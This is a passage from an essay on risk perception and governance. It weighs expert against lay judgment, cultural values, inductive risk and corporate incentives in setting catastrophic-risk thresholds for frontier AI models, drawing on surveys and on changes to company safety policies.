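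Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), made the map famous with a version that rated 81 hazards on 18 scales. One axis, which he called dread risk, combines dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Lay people wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

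The calculation produces only weights, and the names of the axes are the researchers' interpretation of them. Because the map is built from averages, it shows how hazards differ but not how people differ. If a League member and an Active Club member disagree about pesticides, their answers are averaged into the same point.

### Error or a different idea of risk

Slovic reached almost the opposite conclusion to Breyer. He agreed that lay people sometimes lack information, but thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that a death count leaves out. People care whether they can control a danger, whether those who bear it also get the benefits, and whether it could kill thousands at once.

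The 1979 results give this reading good support. All four groups rated the hazards' qualities similarly, and the experts, too, saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. Yet none of those qualities was related to the experts' risk scores, while the League members' and students' scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths. The groups largely agreed about what nuclear power was like but disagreed about whether those features should count as risk, which more information about reactors would not settle.

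Supporters of expert judgment have a good argument against giving extra weight to dread. If a regulator spends more to prevent a dreaded death than an ordinary one, some people die of ordinary causes who could have been saved with the same money, and it is hard to explain to their families why a stranger's fear of radiation mattered more. The argument is weaker against giving extra weight to fairness or the potential for catastrophe. The Dutch nuclear regulators who deliberately set a limit a hundred times stricter for very large accidents were themselves specialists. A count of expected deaths would also not reflect that an AI-assisted pandemic would mostly kill people who had never agreed to the risk and might never have used the model.

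### Whether the experts were more accurate

The evidence that experts and lay people judge risk differently is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic traits that are correlated with risk judgments, so those traits, rather than expertise, might have explained any gap between the groups.

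According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, only one earlier study had tested how accurately experts and lay people judge the size of risks. That study, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in 1985, found that the experts were closer to the true death rates, but it had only 15 of them, from mixed backgrounds. The 2002 study compared insurance underwriters with university students. Both groups had trouble with the scale of some risks, but both ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. Wright and colleagues questioned the common-sense assumption that expert assessors are better at judging how large a risk is.

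A supporter of expert thresholds can reply that underwriters are the wrong experts. The proposal is to ask chemists whether a language model could help someone make a nerve agent, not underwriters or the lawyers and economists who often work in risk assessment. That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes a lot.

This argument supports relying on specialists to judge individual steps in a threat model, but it does not settle who is better at judging the danger as a whole. Specialists can disagree widely even on individual steps, as Anthropic's chemists did over Mythos 5.1.

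### Experts and the public on AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied the psychometric method to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public (their abstract gives 1,110). Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, judging how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

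| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | +78 | +68 |
| determines warfare | +40 | +24 | +72 | +66 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +47 | +5 | +21 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| Average of all 71 scenarios | +25 | +13 | +19 | +35 |

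On average the experts saw less risk and more benefit (+15, against −5 for the public). In the scenarios closest to the catastrophic thresholds, the public thought loss of control and human extinction much more likely than the experts did, but the experts were more worried than the public about criminals and war. The public's greater concern about loss of control and extinction fits the complaint that lay people fear what they have seen in films. However, California's law and the EU's code both cover loss of control, so that fear is not confined to lay people.

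Experts and the public also weighed risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues used regression to predict people's overall judgment of AI from their average risk and benefit ratings. For experts, a point of risk counted about a third as much as a point of benefit (0.195 against 0.623). For the public, it counted about half as much (0.361 against 0.703). A 50-point rise in perceived risk would lower an expert's overall judgment by about 10 points and a lay person's by about 18. Knowledge of AI may explain part of that difference, but how much a risk should count against a benefit is a value judgment. If these experts set a threshold, it could reflect the lower weight they give to risk as well as their knowledge.

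Both groups' answers also fit the affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling, so what seems beneficial also seems safe. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.30 among experts and −0.64 among the public. Supporters of expert judgment can point to the weaker correlation among experts, but it was still negative, and experts who expected more of the scenarios to come true also tended to think better of AI. Other researchers have linked experts' risk judgments to their political and cultural values. These findings don't prove that feelings drove the ratings, because some uses of AI may really be both safer and more useful than others.

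The survey has the weakness that Rowe and Wright found in earlier work, because its experts and its public sample also differ in sex and age. About 78% of the experts were men, against 48% of the public, and their median age was 36.5, against 51. The survey also used the term "expert" loosely. Of the 119 experts, 62 described themselves as well-informed or as having basic knowledge, and the researchers did not select anyone for knowledge of weapons or cybersecurity. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 on average, only moderately bad, which suggests that some people answered carelessly or avoided the ends of the scale. Careless answers would also have pulled the public's estimate of its likelihood toward the middle.

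### Why past deaths cannot settle it

In 1979 researchers could at least compare people's judgments with a death toll. For nuclear power that comparison was partly circular. The experts' scores agreed with the toll, but other experts had estimated that toll using what *Rating the Risks* called "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes".

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no toll from which to estimate the risk, and a record without catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 10%, five years would still pass without one 59% of the time. If it were one in a million, five years would almost always pass without one. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Ruling out a yearly chance above one in 10,000 at 95% confidence would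 take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. That calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, but each new model can do things the last one could not, so the safety record of weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

Better methods of gathering expert estimates may reduce some errors, and experiments can check parts of a threat model. Researchers can test whether novices complete more laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, or whether a model can break into a well-defended network. They have no comparable test of how many people would try to start a pandemic if it became easier, or how far the disease would spread before it was contained.

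## The view that expert estimates carry the experts' values

Some scholars argue that when no experiment can settle a question, specialists' judgments depend partly on their values. If so, a threshold built on expert estimates would bring those values into policy while looking like neutral fact. There are two separate arguments for this view. The psychological argument is that people's values influence what they believe about dangers, usually without their noticing. The philosophical argument is that even a scientist free of such bias has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

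### How societies choose their dangers

The psychological argument grew out of anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that because nobody can worry about every danger at once, each society selects the ones that help defend its way of life. One of their examples was the Lele, a people in what was then Zaire. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and much else, but they worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular people's wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky accepted that these dangers were real, but thought the Lele singled them out because doing so helped to enforce their society's rules.

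They explained American fears in the same way. People who prize equality and distrust big organizations tend to focus on dangers those organizations cause, such as pollution. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, similarly proposed that growing alarm about new technologies among some American elite groups was partly a substitute for a deeper criticism of American society.

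The theory applies equally to environmentalists and to people who find industrial dangers easy to ignore, though it can sound like a way of dismissing environmentalists. It also does not show who is right, since a belief that suits a group can still be true.

### Measuring worldviews

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues used the two worldview scales to make the theory testable with surveys. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures how far a person thinks authority should depend on fixed social roles. The individualism–communitarianism scale measures how far a person thinks people should look after themselves without collective help or interference.

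*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) used a short version with two statements per scale. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person's score toward hierarchy, and wanting a more equal distribution of wealth moves it toward egalitarianism. The other two statements ask whether government should stop telling people how to live and whether it sometimes needs to protect them from themselves. The researchers compare each person with the sample average, so a "hierarchical individualist" is someone above average on both scales.

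Kahan called the main mechanism identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it if everyone around her disagrees. She therefore has a motive to believe what her group believes, whether or not she knows it. She may look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence, trust experts who seem to share her values, and more easily remember events that support her side.

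### The main experiments

White men in America tend to see less risk than other people. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that most of this gap came from about 30% of white men, who rated risks as extremely low. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, tested a cultural explanation on about 1,800 people and found that the influence of sex and race on risk perception depended on a person's worldview. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan concluded that the effect applies only to white men who are hierarchical and individualistic. He attributed this to their skepticism of claims that activities central to their identity are harmful.

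In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman examined how people decide who counts as an expert. They showed 1,500 Americans a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an excerpt in which he said climate change was an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled. When he described climate change as a danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to do so. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

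This may be partly reasonable, since someone with good grounds for thinking that climate change is dangerous also has some grounds for doubting a scientist who disagrees. But it complicates proposals to leave thresholds to "the experts", because people who agree on that principle may have different experts in mind.

In a 2012 survey of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were furthest apart on climate change when they scored high on scientific knowledge and numeracy (skill with numbers). If people disagreed about risk because some of them understood the science poorly, the high scorers should have agreed with one another more than others did.

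The team followed this with an experiment on 1,111 people. Some of them saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse, since 75% of them improved against 84% of the others, but many people notice the 223 and conclude that the cream works. Numerate participants were less likely to make this mistake. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. The researchers also reversed the results for some participants, so that the correct answer favored the ban in some versions and counted against it in others. With the handgun figures, the more numerate participants were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics.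 For the less numerate, the gap was about 25 points.

If the same were true of specialists, their skill could increase their bias by helping them explain away results they disliked. But attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found a similar pattern in 2020 using figures about climate change. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. It is therefore uncertain whether numerate people are more biased, though there is also little support for the claim that they are immune.

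### Problems with the scales

The worldview scales also have problems. They are meant to measure two separate things, but the correlation between them has ranged from 0.22 in an Australian sample to 0.74 in an American one. At the upper end, they come close to measuring a single left–right division. Some of the statements also resemble the opinions they are supposed to explain. For example, asking people whether government should stop telling them how to live overlaps with asking whether it should regulate a hazard.

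The versions of the scales developed in America also perform worse elsewhere, according to Lord (2018) in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. Lord built a British version and tested it on a representative sample of 1,533 people, where it broadly predicted their fears in the expected way. To test whether worldviews cause those fears, Lord reminded some of another 594 people of their own death and gave them material meant to make them more egalitarian. Neither their worldviews nor their views of risk changed. Because the treatment did not change worldviews, the experiment could not show whether worldviews affect views of risk. Surveys alone can't show this either, since upbringing or personal experience could produce both a worldview and a fear.

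### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. This reasoning is known as the argument from inductive risk, and it applies even to unbiased scientists.

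Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey pointed out that a scientist often cannot know how people will use a finding. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, which call for different levels of safety, so no single standard of acceptance could be right for both. Under Jeffrey's proposal, specialists would supply p for the release rule, B/(B + L), and leave B and L to someone with the authority to choose them.

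Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient. Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument, because a person can be 70% confident that it will rain without first deciding that she has enough evidence for that figure.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer, arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different conclusions about how many animals had tumors. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist had to put each in one category or another. Counting the borderline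 cases as tumors risks exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out risks missing it. Many such choices are already built into the data by the time a statistician calculates the probability of cancer.

A defender of Jeffrey can say that scientists should report those uncertainties as well. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that they can keep values out by hedging their conclusions until almost nobody could reasonably doubt them. This works when the hedged conclusion is still informative. If specialists could honestly say only that the chance of a catastrophe was between 0.1% and 20%, a company whose cutoff was 9% would not know whether the risk was above it. Someone would have to narrow the range, and the choices needed to do that would bring values back in.

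Heather Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that neither those consequences nor the scientist's values can ever count as evidence. A scientist who wants a model to be safe, for example, can't treat that wish as a reason to think it is.

### Shown to be dangerous, or not ruled out

Suppose 20 novices try a laboratory task with an AI model's help and 20 others try it without. Ten succeed with the model and six without it, so the success rate is 50% instead of 30%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points. Because that interval includes both zero and large effects, such as 30 points, the trial neither establishes that the model makes novices more capable nor rules out a large effect. Given the same data, a developer that requires proof of danger would release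 the model, while one that requires danger to be ruled out would restrict it.

The usual statistical conventions favor release. Researchers commonly plan studies to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularized the 20% figure, justified it by treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, most people would probably treat a miss as more serious. If the model really raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, a trial the size of the imaginary one would miss the effect about three times in four, far more often than the conventional 20%.

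Asking whether a danger "cannot be ruled out", as OpenAI did with Astra, makes it less likely that a real danger is missed. It still requires a value judgment, because someone has to decide how large an effect matters and how confidently the evidence must exclude it. No trial can rule out every small effect, so a developer that took the phrase literally would restrict almost everything.

Jeffrey would advise companies to publish the interval and let others choose the test. That would improve on a bare "yes" or "no", and companies could do it now. But the interval depends on earlier decisions, such as who counts as a novice, how long participants get and whether a nearly successful attempt counts as a success. These decisions resemble those about the borderline liver slides. The people who run the trial have to make them, and a regulator who sees only the interval may never learn how they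 did it.

### Scientists in other fields

Surveys of scientists about nuclear risk provide the most direct evidence on how experts' values affect risk judgments. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Scientists' views also differed by type of employer, whatever their field. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) surveyed biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico and found that the men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women did. Differences in scientific training did not explain the gap.

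Scientists also disagree about the harm from very small doses of radiation. In *Radiobiological Hormesis, Methodological Value Judgments, and Metascience*, Shrader-Frechette (2001) observed that military and industrial scientists tend to accept the hypothesis that low doses are harmless or beneficial, while medical and environmental scientists tend to reject it. This pattern fits the view that values influence belief, but the two groups also have different training and see different evidence.

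A later survey came closer to separating experts' beliefs from their values. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, questioned 872 scientists and engineers at American national laboratories and 865 scientifically trained members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often criticized nuclear programs. They described three possible relationships between low doses of radiation and cancer, then asked which was most likely to be correct and which one safety standards should assume.

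| Effect of low doses | Laboratories: most likely | Laboratories: for standards | Union: most likely | Union: for standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal below a certain dose | 70.2% | 27.5% | 47.7% | 15.8% |
| Proportional to the dose | 12.0% | 43.2% | 21.1% | 36.2% |
| Disproportionately harmful | 2.6% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 12.1% | 21.4% | 12.3% |

Excluding "don't know" answers, about half of each group wanted standards to assume more danger than they thought likely, and fewer than 1% wanted standards to assume less. These scientists demanded more evidence before they would treat radiation as harmless, which is very close to what Rudner described. Assuming more danger can be expensive. Barke and colleagues cite an official estimate that the cost of a planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion as the permitted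 yearly dose fell from 100 millirem to under 10.

Values helped to predict who wanted the extra caution. Among scientists who thought low doses did minimal harm, each additional point on a seven-point egalitarianism index raised the odds of choosing the strictest assumption for standards by about 35%, so a three-point difference would make the odds about two and a half times as high. Scientists who were more willing to let society impose risks on individuals were less likely to choose that assumption, as were those who wanted experts to make technical decisions. A panel setting AI thresholds might likewise be less cautious than the profession as a whole if its members believe in leaving decisions to experts.

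Political ideology, by contrast, did not predict extra caution in any of the researchers' models. Ideology may still have mattered, because the models also included egalitarianism and other attitudes that overlap with it. But the result is evidence against the simple idea that liberal scientists recommend stricter standards than conservative ones. Even with every value, belief and background characteristic included, the models explained less than a fifth of the variation in how much caution scientists added.

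The survey also gives Jeffrey some support. When the researchers asked about the facts and the standard separately, many scientists answered the two questions differently, so they could evidently tell them apart. A company that asks its specialists only whether a model is "dangerous" loses that distinction. But asking both questions would not remove every influence of values. The laboratory staff and the Union's members also disagreed about which relationship was most likely, and the survey cannot show how much of that disagreement came from values rather than from their different fields.

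The evidence from newer technologies is more mixed. Elizabeth Corley, Dietram Scheufele and Qian Hu surveyed 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists for *Of Risks and Regulations* (2009). Scientists who perceived more risk wanted more regulation, but the benefits they perceived made no significant difference. Men wanted less regulation than women. Genomics is closer to the biological dangers that AI companies worry about. For *Technology Optimism or Pessimism about Genomic Science* (2014), Hochschild and Sen interviewed scientific and medical elites and analyzed about 750 articles by biologists, social scientists and law professors. They found that even experts varied widely in their optimism or pessimism about the field, and examined how values can reinforce or override shared scientific knowledge.

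### Whether expertise protects against bias

The best evidence against the psychological argument comes from Kahan's own 2016 study, in which he and his colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, a group had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that aid workers had left the water for migrants crossing the border illegally, and half read that construction workers building a border fence had left it for themselves. The law gave no reason to treat the aid workers and the construction workers differently.

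The public treated them differently anyway. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found a violation by the aid workers but only 41% found one by the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The public was less sharply divided over the other problem, in which a police officer leaked information to either an abortion-rights or an anti-abortion family planning center.

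Across both problems, members of the public were 22 percentage points (plus or minus 6) more likely to find a violation when that suited their worldview. Judges showed no sign of this bias, at −5 points (plus or minus 12), although a bias of up to about 7 points remains possible. Lawyers also showed almost no effect. For students the figure was 12 points (plus or minus 14), which is too uncertain to tell whether they resembled the judges or the public.

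Yet the same judges divided along cultural lines when the researchers asked about the risks of global warming and legal marijuana. Their training seems to have protected them only while they were doing the work they had trained for. Kahan and colleagues explained this with Howard Margolis's theory that experts learn to recognize the features of a problem that matter, and improve this skill by reviewing their successes and failures. They thought scientists probably have similar protection within their own fields. They said this was a reason to give less weight to the worry about biased scientists, but not to dismiss it, because they had not tested any scientists.

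The result is encouraging for some of the judgments that AI thresholds need. A virologist reading a model's instructions for growing a virus can draw on experience, much as a judge reading a statute can, because she has seen many attempts succeed and fail. Nobody has comparable experience with the parts of a threat model that experiments can't check, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Slovic (1999) argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews influence scientists particularly when working at the limits of their expertise. If that is right, values will matter least when a specialist judges one laboratory step and most when she estimates the overall chance of catastrophe, the number a risk threshold requires.

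Professional training also does not remove values from questions that require value judgments. In an earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, judges' politics affected whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they admitted research on it as evidence. Kahan and colleagues did not regard the constitutional rulings as biased, because the law requires a moral judgment there. Applying a threshold that depends on whether a model's help is "meaningful" requires one too.

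## The view that company interests and recruitment decide

Most people who judge whether an AI model is too dangerous to release work for the company that built it, or need that company's permission to examine it. Some critics think this matters more than the assessors' worldviews. A salary can affect what a specialist believes, companies and a few funders decide who gets to be a specialist, and managers can rewrite a threshold that has started costing the company money. If so, an egalitarian and an individualist at the same company might reach much the same answer.

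The incentive exists even if nobody's estimates are biased, since a developer would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe.

### Toxicologists and their employers

The best-known evidence that employers affect risk judgments comes from toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. One question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Regulators rely heavily on such studies, so the answer matters to companies that sell chemicals.

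Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, against about half of those in universities and government. The industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence in animal tests generally than their colleagues did, but lost it when a test found cancer. In a shorter version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called this an "affiliation bias". The researchers repeated the question in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) and in Britain for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996).

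| Agreed that cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, 1994 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry respondents came lowest each time, but the gap shrank. The British survey had roughly 116 respondents from industry and 82 from universities, so chance could plausibly explain a ten-point difference between them. The Canadian groups were smaller still. Fewer than four in ten toxicologists returned either survey.

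There are also scientific reasons to doubt these studies. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists thought the studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. British government toxicologists had no chemicals to sell, yet their agreement fell from 50.0% for animal tests in general to 35.2% for tests that found cancer. Among industry toxicologists it fell further, from 51.7% to 29.7%, and among university toxicologists it hardly changed.

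Other answers in the British survey suggest that pay is not the whole explanation. University toxicologists were also more likely than those in industry to see at least a moderate risk in suntanning and alcohol, and chemical companies have no obvious reason to play down either. Some of the gap may come from who goes into industry. Women made up 38.1% of the university respondents but only 22.9% of those from industry, and women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did. The groups also had different kinds of experience. Slovic and colleagues concluded that affiliation had a real effect but that they could not separate its causes.

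The remedy for company influence on AI thresholds depends on its cause. If a salary changes a specialist's judgment, companies could pay into an independent fund that hires the assessors. If people who see less danger are more likely to join a company, having the fund employ those same people would do little.

### AI experts on conflicts of interest

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set the limits. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mainly rich countries. Of those invited, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

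The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average score, at −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

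The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. That is a weak claim, since someone can accept it and still think conflicts of interest usually don't matter. A stronger result is that respondents worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had exceeded a threshold (1.56).

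The researchers then compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else. These were the largest differences they reported:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute should help identify systems that need a closer look | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
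| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Most of these gaps are in the direction the critics would expect. Private-sector respondents were less keen on outside scrutiny and less worried about the quality of the tests. They also leaned slightly against tying capability thresholds to a stated level of risk. Doing so would make it easier for an outsider to argue that a company had set its limit too high. But on average, private-sector respondents still supported telling a public body.

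The comparison rests on few people. Of the respondents who gave their sector, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society. That makes about 25 people from the private sector, and not all of them necessarily worked for AI developers. Their averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the true number behind them may be 24 or even 12. With 98 statements to compare, chance alone would produce about five differences that pass the usual 95% test, although some of these look too large for that. (The printed confidence interval for the first difference runs from −0.148 to −0.43 and so leaves out the difference itself, −0.955. The lower end was probably meant to be −1.48.)

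The sample was 64.7% male, and almost half lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues called their results suggestive rather than authoritative, partly because a survey about thresholds may imply that thresholds are a good idea. The respondents also had interests of their own. Academia and civil society accounted for nearly half of those who gave a sector, and respondents rated academic institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28) highest as sources of advice and the general public lowest (0.66).

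### Thresholds under competition

Surveys can show what people think of conflicts of interest, but looking at what companies did when keeping a threshold hurt their business can help show whether commercial pressure changes thresholds.

Anthropic's first policies said the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and would pause if necessary. The limit they described did not depend on other companies, though according to GovAI the policy always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

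In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its industry-wide recommendations and dropped its implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model changed from a commitment to a recommendation. The company also removed a lower threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, and the written case is only a recommendation.

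Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it slowed down and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Critics make a similar argument about company assessors.

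GovAI's analysts at first disliked the change to Anthropic's policy, mainly because they thought it made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They viewed it more favorably after a closer look, because they thought the competitive problem was real, doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They added that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem.

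OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It reasons that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Among other conditions, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Critics saw the clause as inviting a race to the bottom. The conditions partly answer this criticism, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

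The release rule from earlier, B/(B + L), shows how much such an exception could matter. If a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as losing the benefits (L = 1,000B), the threshold is about 0.1%. If a rival has released a similar model and the company thinks 90% of the harm would happen anyway, it counts only the extra harm, 100B, and its threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1%. The company accepts about ten times the risk without learning anything about its own model or changing its values.

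The calculation may be correct for each company separately, but its rival can reason the same way, so each company's release helps justify the other's. The 90% is also an estimate, and the company that makes it benefits from a high figure.

None of this proves that commercial interest was the real motive. Anthropic's staff may believe that the world is safer with their company among the leaders, and they could be right. An outsider can't easily distinguish that belief from self-interest, because both would lead to the same policy. Anthropic's November pause in general releases fits a simple profit motive less well, since no binding promise required it.

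### Who becomes an assessor

Companies also influence thresholds by choosing whom to hire. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that the field of AI safety has a shared culture rooted in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority). They described how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions bring people into the field and reinforce its ideas. These people then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations. A company's staff, its outside evaluators and the officials who read their reports may therefore have learned to think about risk from the same sources.

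Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed in *Science* in 2023 that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count.

The people and organizations that fund, write and assess AI risk policies can be closely connected, which is the kind of overlap Ahmed and colleagues had in mind. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and later led the development of Anthropic's February 2026 policy. GovAI has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and its analysts ended up cautiously approving of the policy. The grants don't make their analysis wrong, and they also criticized the policy at length.

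Shared origins are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it, and until recently few other funders were interested. Recruitment from this community should also make thresholds stricter, at least for catastrophic harms, because many people join it out of fear of AI. The toxicologists who worked in industry, by contrast, saw less risk than their colleagues. If recruitment does make thresholds stricter, it counteracts the effect of a company's commercial interests, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

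But a second round of selection happens inside the companies. Someone who thinks a developer is reckless may refuse to work there or leave. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Departures like his leave risk assessment to colleagues who are more comfortable with the company's decisions, even if nobody pressures them.

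### Outside assessors

Showing a company's evidence to outsiders is the most direct way to test whether the company's position affects its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI both began doing this on a larger scale in autumn 2026.

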